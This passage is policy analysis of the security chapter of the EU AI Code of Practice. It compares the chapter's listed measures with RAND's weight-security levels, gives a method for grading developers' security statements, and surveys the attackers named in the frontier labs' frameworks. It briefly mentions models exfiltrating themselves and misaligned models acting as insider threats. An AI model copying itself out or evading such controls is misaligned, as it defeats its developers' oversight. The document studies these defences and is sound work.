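The final Code dropped the SL3 label but kept the attackers that SL3 is defined against. The non-state attackers that Samwald and colleagues describe are RAND's external OC3 attackers, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. The Security Goal must also cover insiders, who make up the rest of OC3. An SL3 system can likely stop OC3 attackers, so a signatory that names only these two groups has in effect chosen SL3 as its goal.

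The retreat is therefore smaller than the missing SL3 label suggests, but it still matters. If the Code required SL3 by name, the AI Office could check a company's measures against RAND's benchmark item by item, and a company that fell short would have to explain why. As written, the Code only requires signatories to report how far they align with RAND's guidance, and it sets no fixed point at which SL4 becomes necessary.

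The published explanations do not settle why the drafters removed the fixed level. When the third draft came out, the chairs stressed balancing clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves. This could be a reason for removing a fixed level, but they said it about a draft that apparently still contained one. One documented case of outside influence on the chapter has no bearing on the choice of SL3. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company, which runs bug-bounty programmes for clients, argued during the drafting for red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties. HackerOne says the final text reflects many of its recommendations, and all three measures appear in some form in Appendix 4.5.

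### Where the listed measures fall on RAND's scale

The table below matches each measure listed in Appendix 4 to the first RAND security level whose benchmarks include the whole measure or a close equivalent. The two texts rarely use the same words, so some placements are arguable.

| Code no. | Listed measure, in brief | First RAND level | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(1) | Identity and access management | SL3 | Most parts appear at SL1 or SL2, but 802.1X only at SL3 |
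| 4.1(2) | Email filters | SL2 | Email security tools |
| 4.1(3) | Policies on removable media | SL2 | Staff learn not to plug in untrusted devices; SL3 blocks the ports |
| 4.1(4) | Software updates | SL1 | Usually within two weeks; SL3 allows two days for critical updates on staff devices |
| 4.2(1) | Registry of all copies | SL3 | A few centrally managed locations; SL2 still allows untracked copies |
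| 4.2(2) | Alerts about copying to unmanaged devices | SL2 | Monitoring of copies across the network |
| 4.2(3) | 256-bit encryption with protected keys | SL2 | Same strength, with a key management system |
| 4.2(4) | Decryption only into temporary memory | None | The nearest measure is decryption inside a trusted execution environment, at SL4 |
| 4.2(5) | Confidential computing | SL4 | "When available" |
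| 4.2(6) | Restricted and inspected sites | SL3 | Guards at SL2; sweeps for intruders and devices at SL3 |
| 4.3(1) | Explicit authorisation for access | SL2 | Access by need, with hardware security keys |
| 4.3(2) | Review of interface code | SL3 | The security team certifies interfaces as hard to abuse |
| 4.3(3) | Hardened interfaces and output caps | SL3 | In software; SL4 moves the caps into hardware |
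| 4.3(4) | Few people with access through unhardened interfaces | SL3 | Free access only on an isolated network, for up to 50 people |
| 4.4(1) | Background checks | SL3 | All employees; those with access to weights again every six months |
| 4.4(2) | Training on insider threats | SL3 | Part of the insider threat programme |
| 4.4(3) | Sandboxes against self-exfiltration | None | No measure aimed at the model itself |
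| 4.4(4) | Checks of training data | None | RAND covers theft and leaves out data tampering |
| 4.5(1) | Independent external reviews | SL2 | Mandatory, without the Code's conditions |
| 4.5(2) | Frequent red-teaming | SL3 | An outside test at SL2; continuous and physical tests at SL3 |
| 4.5(3) | Bug bounties | SL2 | Same measure |
| 4.5(4) | Integrity testing of staff | SL4 | "Occasional" testing |
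| 4.5(5) | Reporting channels for third parties | SL2 | Vulnerability-discovery programmes |
| 4.5(6) | Endpoint and intrusion detection | SL2 | Antivirus software and firewalls at SL1; integrated detection at SL2 |
| 4.5(7) | Security team that responds to incidents | SL2 | Basic capability at SL1; on call around the clock at SL2 |

Of the 25 measures the Code lists, 11 appear in RAND's benchmarks by SL2, nine more at SL3 and two at SL4. The other three have no counterpart there, so the Code's list is broader than RAND's in some places, particularly on tampering with training data and on models that copy themselves.

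RAND and the Code both list confidential computing, but only RAND specifies that it must withstand physical attacks on the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) reports that the makers of commercial AI processors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. A company could therefore use confidential computing on processors sold today and satisfy the Code's listed measure, but still fall short of SL4's version of it.

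### How far Appendix 4 takes a company

The SL3 measures that Appendix 4 does not list include some of those RAND considers most important against insiders and skilled criminals:

- approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code, and by several for copying the full weights;
- separate machines for weights and encryption keys, shared with no other customer or less secure program;
- two independent layers of defence;
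- suppliers whose security matches the company's own, and an inventory of all installed software;
- regular comparison of running software with a protected reference copy, to detect tampering;
- limits on how much one user can query the model, and detection of attempts to reconstruct it from its answers;
- an elite outside red team with a large budget, access to the company's code and employee credentials.

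RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes decoy copies of the weights that trigger an alert when someone opens them. Omitting them matters less, because many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective.

Supplier security is probably the most serious gap. RAND's experts estimated that an OC3 attacker has a 60 to 80 per cent chance (a score of 4) of getting closer to the weights through services and equipment that an average company uses. Good email filters and data centre guards do little against a compromised supplier. RAND stresses that extra investment against one type of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so the two SL4 measures in Appendix 4 cannot offset this weakness.

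A company that implemented every listed measure and nothing else would end up between SL2 and SL3. It would have much of SL3's protection against insiders and most of SL2, but not the review of suppliers' security that SL2 requires. Its Security Goal, however, has to cover OC3 attackers. If RAND's benchmark is roughly right about what stopping them takes, the listed measures are not enough to meet that goal. This supports reading them as a minimum. It also gives an assessor specific questions to ask, such as whether one engineer can change the code that controls access to the weights, and whether the company rents machines that it shares with other customers. A signatory should be able to answer these questions, though good answers may differ from RAND's list.

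### How well the levels work as a yardstick

RAND did not design the levels for enforcement. It calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them over time. It runs no certification scheme, so a company that claims SL3 has normally assessed itself. The claim is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the company intends to stop OC3 attackers, that it has implemented the measures in RAND's benchmark, or that its defences would in fact hold. Someone could check the second claim, but only testing against realistic attacks could give good evidence of the third.

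The experts largely accepted the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks, while for SL3 some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether output caps work at all and how many people can safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND's scale is therefore more reliable around the Code's minimum than for a company that claims protection against states.

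Even at SL3, an assessor should not treat RAND's numbers as settled. RAND suggests capping total output at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, but its illustration gives each approved researcher one gigabyte a month and allows 50 accounts. Together these accounts could extract 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. RAND also warns that a thief might need only four bits of each weight. If the model stores 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy would take up 250 gigabytes. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could extract that copy in five months, while one dishonest researcher would need more than 20 years. The cap therefore protects well against a single insider but much less well against an intruder who has taken over the account system.

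RAND defines attackers by their people, time and money, which is a further difficulty because AI changes how much attackers can achieve with each. In 2024, RAND scored the attacks and marked seven routes as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and attacks on AI software. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, although AI models can help with that too.

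RAND's definitions partly account for attackers' use of AI, because they compare an operation's capability with that of a team of a given size. Three people who do the work of ten with AI tools count as an OC3 attacker. But the assumption that criminal groups stop at OC3 becomes unreliable. METR's sample policy sets its threshold for unacceptable cyber risk at a model that can carry out state-grade attacks at no greater cost than human experts. If criminals obtained such a model, they might mount OC4 operations on the budget the Code assigns to non-state attackers. A signatory whose Security Goal repeats the Code's figures should therefore explain what it assumes about attackers' use of AI.

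RAND gives other reasons why its estimates may be too low. States conceal their best methods, and most of their major operations never become public. States also reuse tools they already paid for, so the market price of an attack overstates what it costs them.

Despite these weaknesses, the levels remain useful for comparing companies because they give security teams a common description of the attacker. An assessor who reads "SL3" in a company's document should ask which version of the benchmark the company used, who checked it, and which measures it left out or replaced.

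### Work on SL5 and on algorithmic secrets

Thiergart and colleagues have begun drafting a standard for SL5, the top security level. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical track of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not imply that they endorse the text. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

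The design starts with a network with no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the most sensitive weights. These machines run only approved, cryptographically signed code, and each enclave occupies a single building. A physical limit on bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft even if every other protection fails. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted storage devices, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

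This first version focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as buildings and processors with new security features. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a company cannot add these at short notice. A signatory that expects its models to attract top-priority state operations within three years would therefore already need to be planning buildings and negotiating with chip makers, even though the Code lets it phase in security.

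The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. It treats misaligned AI models as a distinct insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to a later version. Because the network is closed to the outside, the design covers development, training and internal use but provides no way to serve customers. The Code applies to models on the market, so a signatory that aimed for SL5 would need a separate solution for serving them. RAND proposed sealed hardware devices that hold the weights and can run the model but never output the weights, though in 2024 it knew of no working example.

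Protecting the weights still leaves the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five attacker grades to this knowledge, lists 44 routes of attack and defines five separate "insight security levels". Such knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. Output caps and weight registries do little to protect it. A company that reached SL3 for its weights could still lose the knowledge that a well-funded rival needs to train a similar model.

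## How to grade a security statement against an objective

Companies rarely write about security in the order or wording of Appendix 4, so an assessor has to match their statements to its objectives one at a time. Much of this requires judgement, and a written reason for each grade lets someone else check it.

### The procedure

1. Collect the company's current documents and note the version and date of each. The main ones are its safety framework, its system cards (the reports that accompany new models), its security page and anything it publishes to comply with EU or Californian law.
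2. Take one objective and split it into its parts.
3. Quote the nearest statement word for word, along with any footnote that limits it.
4. Give the statement one of the five grades below.
5. Write down the reason, and whether the statement is a promise or describes a control that the company says it already has.

The Californian documents are useful because the state's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights. According to the National Law Review, they must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. The EU Code requires signatories to give each update of their framework a version number, a date and a changelog.

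Footnotes can change a grade. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the ASL-3 security standard, which lists internal employees among the attackers it covers. A footnote excludes employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

The assessor grades the statement against the objective, because the Code lets a company replace the listed measure. If several current documents address the same objective, the assessor should read them together, since a system card may state the scope that the framework leaves out.

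### The five grades

The sample sentences are invented. All of them respond to objective 4.3(1), which calls for preventing unnecessary access to weights through interfaces.

| Grade | When to give it | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Met in words | The statement covers every part of the objective and passes all five tests below | "Since March 2026, only approved staff and software can reach the weights of any model we have not published. Staff log in with a hardware key, and we review the list every three months." |
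| Partly met | It describes a relevant control already in place, but omits part of the objective or leaves the scope, date or conditions open | "Our researchers use hardware keys to access model weights." |
| Vague | It addresses the objective, but describes no specific control in place or says nothing that anyone could disprove | "We restrict access to our most sensitive assets in line with best practice." |
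| Silent | No collected document addresses the objective | "Customers can choose which of their employees use our service." (The nearest sentence, but about something else) |
| Excluded | The company says it does not pursue the objective | "We do not limit which of our researchers can access model weights." |

"Met in words" is a grade for the statement alone, since the company may not be doing what it says. "Excluded" differs from the Code's open-weight exemption, which removes a whole model from the comparison.

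### Telling "vague" from "met in words"

Five tests separate a usable statement from a vague one:

- **A named control.** The summary of METR's sample framework, written largely to fit the Code, includes "insider threat mitigations" among the required measures. A company that copied this phrase would have named an aim but no control. "Two people must approve every copy of the weights" names one.
- **A stated scope.** The reader should be able to tell which models, machines and people the control covers. "We encrypt model weights" could mean every copy or only those on the main servers.
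- **A stated time.** The control should already be in place, and the statement or its document should have a date.
- **No escape clause.** Phrases such as "where feasible" and "we aim to" let a company do nothing without breaking its word. "As appropriate" does the same, even though the company may have copied it from the Code. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a set of security improvements by July 2027. It could miss any one of them and still reach the goal.
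- **A way it could be found false.** The assessor should be able to describe a discovery that would contradict the statement. No discovery could contradict "we take security extremely seriously".

A statement that fails the first or last test is vague, because nobody would know what to check. A statement that describes only future controls is also vague. A statement that passes those tests but leaves its scope, date or conditions open is partly met.

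A statement can be easy to disprove and still provide little evidence that a developer meets an objective. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles. The figure is precise and dated, but no objective requires it, and it does not show whether anyone monitors security alerts overnight.

### A worked example: weights in use

Objective 4.2(5) calls for preventing unauthorised access to weights in use, and its listed measure is confidential computing with attestation. A statement like this invented one would be met in words:

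"Since 1 June 2026, every server that runs one of our unpublished models has decrypted the weights only inside a hardware-protected environment. Our key server releases the decryption key only after checking a signed measurement of that environment's software."

An auditor could disprove the statement by finding one server that received the key without the check. Even if true, the statement would not rule out every theft. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that confidential computing does not stop, including software flaws, physical attacks, a compromised administrator of the key service, and side channels (clues such as timing or power use).

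Amazon partly meets the objective. It writes in its Frontier Model Safety Framework that the servers it uses to train and run models on AWS, its cloud business, are based on its Nitro system, "which provides confidential computing properties natively across the fleet". The statement names a system, specifies a scope, uses the present tense and contains no escape clause.

Amazon does not specify in its statement which "properties" it means. According to AWS, Nitro gives the cloud's operators no way to access customers' machines, so this protection is always on. Customers can also choose to attest to the state of a system with two related products, NitroTPM and Nitro Enclaves. Amazon does not say in the statement whether its own model servers use attestation, or whether Nitro keeps the weights from the engineers who administer those servers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design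 of Mantle* mentions that Amazon uses NitroTPM attestation internally, but does not connect this with model weights.

The claim could at least be found false. In a slide deck, AWS (2026) points out that its service terms make the restrictions on operators legally binding, and says it has mathematically proved that part of Nitro isolates virtual machines from each other. A customer could sue over a breach of the terms, and a specialist with access to the proof could look for errors in it. To be graded "met in words", Amazon would also have to say that its model servers receive the key to the weights only after attestation, and when that began.

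Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) gets a grade of **vague**, lower than Amazon's sentence, though it gives much more technical detail. It describes a small trusted program, the loader, that runs on its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI processor. The loader accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed. A key server releases the decryption key only after attestation.

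However, this was a design, and Anthropic was still "working on a system" based on it and thought it was too soon to forecast what specific designs would follow. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), the longer paper published alongside it, covers design principles and security risks. Anthropic also explained that the features needed to share encrypted memory with an AI processor were not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. Anthropic was candid about this gap but named no control that an assessor could check.

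Two other documents do not raise the grade. The ASL-3 report describes limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights, but these count mainly towards the objectives on interfaces in Appendix 4.3. An intruder who controlled a server could read its memory without approval. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its roadmap that it had built a prototype to check that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This helps detect tampering but does not keep the weights secret. The roadmap's plan to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" is only a promise.

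Google DeepMind cannot be graded yet. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of safety frameworks, the company's September 2025 framework refers to RAND's security levels but does not specify the measures for reaching them, because the company expects these to change substantially. An assessor cannot infer a specific control from the level here. RAND's benchmark includes confidential computing only from SL4, so a company that aims for SL3 has not implied that it uses it. The comparison summarises only one Google DeepMind document, and the company may describe its controls elsewhere, so an assessor should search its system cards and security pages before choosing between "vague" and "silent".

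These grades rank the companies' statements, which may not match their actual security. Anthropic may have built the system since 2025 without announcing it, and Amazon's servers may lack the attestation that would complete its claim.

### From grades to a floor and a ceiling

Suppose a company receives these grades for the 25 objectives: 8 met in words, 5 partly met, 4 vague, 7 silent and 1 excluded. The floor counts only the objectives met in words, which gives 8/25, or 32 per cent. The ceiling counts every objective except the excluded one, which gives 24/25, or 96 per cent, because the company may meet the other 16 without having said so in full.

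The 64-point range measures how little the company has disclosed. Two secretive companies could have the same range even if one had excellent security and the other had poor security.

| Case | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements only | 8/25 (32%) | 24/25 (96%) |
| An audit confirms 5 of the 7 silent objectives | 13/25 (52%) | 24/25 (96%) |
| The audit finds those 5 unmet | 8/25 (32%) | 19/25 (76%) |
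| Public statements only, without Appendix 4.1 | 4/21 (19%) | 20/21 (95%) |

Either audit narrows the range by 20 points, but only the first reflects well on the company's security. The five objectives it confirms also rest on better evidence than the original eight, which are supported only by the company's word. If an audit disproved one of those eight claims, the bottom of the range would fall. An assessor should therefore report confirmed objectives separately from those the company only claims to meet.

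In the last row, four of the eight objectives met in words are the routine ones in Appendix 4.1. Excluding them lowers the floor from 32 to 19 per cent. A company can raise its floor with little effort by describing such measures, so the floor without them is worth reporting alongside the main figure.

A single score is worse because it depends on how each grade is weighted. If "partly met" counted as half and "vague" as a quarter, the same company would score 11.5 out of 25, or 46 per cent. Nothing justifies those weights, and different ones would change the ranking of companies.

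Any average also hides the weakest route, which may be all a thief needs. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success by each of five routes and a 60 per cent chance by a sixth. The average is about 12 per cent, but an attacker who picks the best route succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Anthropic's roadmap similarly describes security as fundamentally about "the strength of the weakest link". A low grade on one objective doesn't always open a route, because some objectives protect the same route. For example, a thief who gets past the email filter may still run into the limit on outgoing data. The assessor should therefore look for routes on which every relevant objective has a low grade.

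### Common errors

A company may have security measures that its documents do not mention. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes only a selection from more than 100 new controls, and the company removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers. If an assessor finds no mention of a weight registry, it is accurate to write that the company "does not state" whether it has one, and to list the documents and search terms used. Writing that the company "has no registry of its weights" would be an error. It would be just as wrong to assume that the company has strong security it keeps secret.

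Counting a promise as a control is a mistake. Verbs such as "will", "plan" and "explore" usually indicate a promise. Amazon, for example, describes its present controls as a baseline for "more advanced security approaches being designed and developed", so only the baseline counts today.

Plans also change. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it planned to run models in isolated environments soon and considered the substance of that phase broadly achieved, although it had not focused on matching physical security. An assessor would have been wrong to count the goal as a control in the spring, but would have missed the later progress by dismissing it in May.

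Comparisons of safety frameworks go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's comparison and a June 2026 copy of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* both use the May 2025 version (2.2) of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 turned some mitigations, such as RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the company's commitment to pause, but did not lower any existing mitigation. An assessor who used version 2.2 could therefore credit Anthropic with a commitment it has withdrawn.

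Old descriptions of controls may also no longer be accurate. Anthropic promises in its roadmap to keep protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026, but says the specific tools may change. This supports the view that its security has not weakened overall, but does not show that a particular control from May 2025 is still running.

Two people should grade each statement separately and then compare results, because careful readers can disagree about the same text. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that Anthropic's policy does not cover theft by a company's cloud partners, and another cites the policy to argue that it does.

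Suppose a second grader assesses the invented company and gives 6 met in words, 6 partly met, 6 vague, 6 silent and 1 excluded. The two graders agree on 19 of the 25 objectives, or 76 per cent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Given how often each of them uses each grade, chance alone would produce agreement on about 23 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

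κ = (0.76 − 0.232) / (1 − 0.232) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. But kappa does not show which disagreements matter most. Two of the six disagreements here are between "met in words" and "partly met", and they lower the floor from 32 to 24 per cent. The other four do not affect the floor or the ceiling. The graders should settle the two borderline cases by rereading the quoted statements, and publish both floors if they still disagree.

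## Which attackers developers say they guard against

The 25 objectives are only as strict as the Security Goal, so an assessor should identify that goal before grading anything else. Outsiders do not see the Model Report and can read only the company's safety framework and related announcements, which may name different attackers than the company has named to the AI Office.

A gap between a company's public framework and Measure 6.1 is a reason to question the company, but does not prove that it has broken the Code, because other documents may cover the missing measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, leaves regulatory duties that go beyond the policy to separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers weight protection. Anthropic announced it in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53.

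### The stated goals side by side

Anthropic's policy is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and replaced version 3.3 of 26 May. Since the February 2026 rewrite (version 3.0), the policy has had two separate lists of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to implement whatever its rivals do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to implement alone.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, recommends a security level for each "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It replaced version 3.0 of September 2025.

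OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026, so an assessor should check for a newer version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which rates the GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, is the clearest recent evidence of what the framework requires.

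| Goal | Capability that triggers it | Attackers named or left out | RAND level cited | Stage | Force | Place on RAND's attacker scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan, basic weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Non-state attackers; leaves out some insiders | None | Not specified | Commitment to keep current protections or better | OC3 outsiders and some OC3 insiders; fairly sure |
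| Anthropic's own plan, novel weapons | Ability to replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Same as above | None | Not specified | Commitment to protections at least as strong as above | Same as above |
| Anthropic's industry advice, basic weapons | Same as the first row | Opportunistic thieves | None | Not specified | Recommendation | OC2; fairly sure |
| Anthropic's industry advice, novel weapons | Same as the second row | Well-resourced, well-staffed attackers; leaves out those bound by a credible safety regime | Roughly SL4 | Not specified | Recommendation | OC4; fairly sure |
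| Anthropic's industry advice, automated research | Full replacement of its research staff, or a doubling of AI progress | Groups backed by top-tier states, and insiders with full access; leaves out those in a safety regime | Roughly SL4 | Not specified | Recommendation | OC4 or OC5; unsure |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers; no higher level for states | SL2+ (SL2 with additions) | Development and release | Recommendation, with alternatives | OC2, and at least part of OC3; moderately sure |
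| Google DeepMind, faster research | Model use has substantially sped up AI progress | "Threat actors" in general | SL3 | Development and release | Recommendation, with alternatives | OC3; fairly sure |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | Full automation of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | "Threat actors" in general | SL4 | Development and release | Recommendation for the whole field | OC4; fairly sure |
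| OpenAI, Critical cyber rating | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | The rating concerns the model's ability, not the thief's | None in the rating | Development and before release | Requirement of its own framework | Cannot be placed |

The security goals that Anthropic and Google set for their most immediate risks are close to the Code's minimum. Both companies recommend but do not require SL4, which is meant to stop states, and only for more capable models.

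### How sure the placements are

In its newest policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls", but doesn't name the attackers they should stop. Its current goal has to be inferred by also reading its report on activating ASL-3 in May 2025, which describes measures to protect the weights "against non-state threat actors". The company now uses the ASL labels only for protections it already has, after finding that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid.

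"Non-state" describes who the attackers are, not how strong they are. It would include OC3 criminals as well as companies or criminal groups with far more money than OC3 assumes. Placing the goal at OC3 is therefore reasonable for outsiders. The insider half of OC3 is less certain, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it cited this change as an example of useful flexibility, based on a better understanding of the threats. Measure 6.1 sets no minimum strength for insiders, so it is debatable whether the remaining coverage is enough.

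Google's lowest level, SL2+, is easier to match to the Code's wording. Google DeepMind defines it as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", the two groups that Measure 6.1 names. Its examples of these measures, such as background checks and reviews of training data for tampering, also resemble those in Appendix 4. This suggests that the company revised its framework with the Code in mind, although it does not say so.

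But "designed to address risks from" a group is weaker than "likely to stop" it, the wording RAND uses to define its levels. Google also follows RAND's goals and principles without adopting its lists of measures, and says that the additions "may include" the examples Google gives. Readers can be confident that SL2+ aims to stop OC2 attackers, but less confident that it aims to stop OC3 attackers. If SL2+ aimed to stop OC3 attackers fully, it would be hard to distinguish from SL3, which Google recommends separately for more dangerous models.

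Google's reasoning about biological and chemical weapons also focuses on attackers below OC3. The company argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of an OC3-level theft. This holds for groups that want to steal the model for their own use. But a more capable group could steal the weights to sell or publish, and weaker groups could then get them without breaking in. For this kind of theft, the relevant attacker is the strongest one with any motive to steal the weights.

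Anthropic's recommendation on automated research has the opposite problem, because it names stronger attackers than the security it cites is meant to stop. Anthropic wants a developer to show that no group of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more dangerous by stealing the weights, and suggests security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND did not design SL4 to stop states' top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. The recommendation could therefore belong under OC4, based on the security it cites, or OC5, based on the attackers it names.

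### Statements that name no attacker

OpenAI's rating for Astra describes what the model can do. The company adds that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", but "stronger" only compares these safeguards with earlier ones. For example, a measure that stops a skilled hobbyist would count as stronger than one that does not. Although the rating is specific, the quoted phrase on its own is vague as a Security Goal by the tests used for grading statements.

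OpenAI's framework, which the rating is part of, does not resolve this. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' frameworks as they stood in November 2025 and found that OpenAI's gave only illustrative examples of security controls. OpenAI could replace any of these examples without breaking a commitment.

The same comparison covers Meta's framework of July 2025 and xAI's of August 2025. Meta chooses safeguards based on each model's risk assessment, capabilities and release plans rather than prescribing a fixed set. Its examples include fine-tuning, misuse filtering and blocking access from certain countries. xAI's safeguards include safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters on inputs and outputs. Both companies' safeguards mostly restrain people who use a model through the company's own service, not someone who has stolen the weights, so the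 comparison can't be used to place either company on the OC scale. An assessor would need to check which attackers, if any, the information security section of each framework names.

METR counts twelve published policies of this kind, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. As signatories of the Code, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI must tell the AI Office which attackers they guard against for any covered model, even if their public frameworks omit this. Meta has not signed the Code and has no such duty.

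### States as expected attackers

Google's reasoning about cyberattacks is relevant to the Code's phrase "other expected threat actors" because it shows how a company can expect an attacker and still not plan for it. Google DeepMind accepts that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still recommends only SL2+, reasoning that higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation, since defenders could also use AI and society could adapt after a theft.

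This argument concerns how much harm a theft would do, and it may be right, since software companies could use similar models to find and fix the flaws first. But repair times vary widely, and hospitals and factories often run old systems that nobody can patch quickly. More importantly, states would still be expected attackers even if a theft did little harm. If Google's Security Goal under the Code followed the same reasoning, the AI Office could ask why the goal omitted an attacker that Google itself had described as interested.

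Anthropic recommends a different way to exclude attackers, which is to calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Those inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This makes sense if security is meant to keep a dangerous model away from reckless users. However, the exclusion would depend on a regime credible enough to bind states or large companies, and an assessor should not accept it before one exists.

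Anthropic also promises less security than it thinks is necessary. It tells the industry that models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons would likely need security at roughly SL4. Its own plan for the same models is protection "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. That wording allows for stronger protection, but Anthropic would still keep its promise if it defended such a model only against non-state attackers. An official who doubted Anthropic's Security Goal could cite the company's recommendation as evidence.

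### When the levels take effect

A security level tied to a capability applies only once the company decides that a model has reached that capability, whereas the Code requires a Security Goal for every covered model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's latest model in that comparison, had reached none of the critical levels. The framework's recommended security levels therefore did not yet apply to it. The model had only set off an early warning for cyber capabilities, which led Google to test more often and speed up its safeguards. For models below the thresholds, Google refers to its general security programme and, without specifying an attacker, to "state-of-the-art security mitigations".

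The thresholds can trigger stronger security late. Google recommends SL3 for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has substantially sped up progress compared with historical rates. By the time anyone could measure that speedup, the weights would have been in use for months under their earlier protection. Google tries to reduce this delay with alert thresholds, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level. It also says it applies safeguards before that point "where appropriate".

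Anthropic's highest threshold is also demanding. Models would cross it either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress through automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both computing power and efficiency in a year, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

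In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that progress at a constant or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not suggest. This definition is sensible for predicting acceleration but a poor trigger for weight security, because a model that does most of the work of a leading laboratory would be well worth stealing even if other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

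The frameworks also differ in whether they cover development. Google requires adequate security before "further development or deployment" of a model at a critical level, so in principle the rule applies during training, but its full capability assessment is only due before a new model's first external release. OpenAI explicitly applies its stronger safeguards during development. Anthropic's plan for its current protections does not specify a stage. The version it replaced in February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was clearer because it committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

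### Recommended levels and the ways around them

Google uses the word "recommend" for the move to SL2+, although the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as a commitment to a higher security standard. Google can also pass a model at a critical level without the recommended security if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what others apply to similar models. It can do the same if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

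Comparing security with other developers' could weaken it across the industry. Suppose Google and a competitor both have models that should be protected at SL3, but the competitor protects its model only at SL2. Google could then also use SL2 and call it adequate. If the competitor followed the same rule, it could justify SL2 by pointing to Google, and neither company would have to reach SL3. Google does not have to use the clause, and it writes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. But readers cannot tell from the framework when Google has used the clause.

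Commitment 6 has no similar clause. Its open-weight exemption depends on a rival's weights being public, not on their being poorly guarded. The AI Office has also reportedly taken a strict view of marginal-risk arguments elsewhere in the Code. A rival's poor security would therefore be a weak justification for a signatory's low Security Goal.

### Promises that depend on rivals

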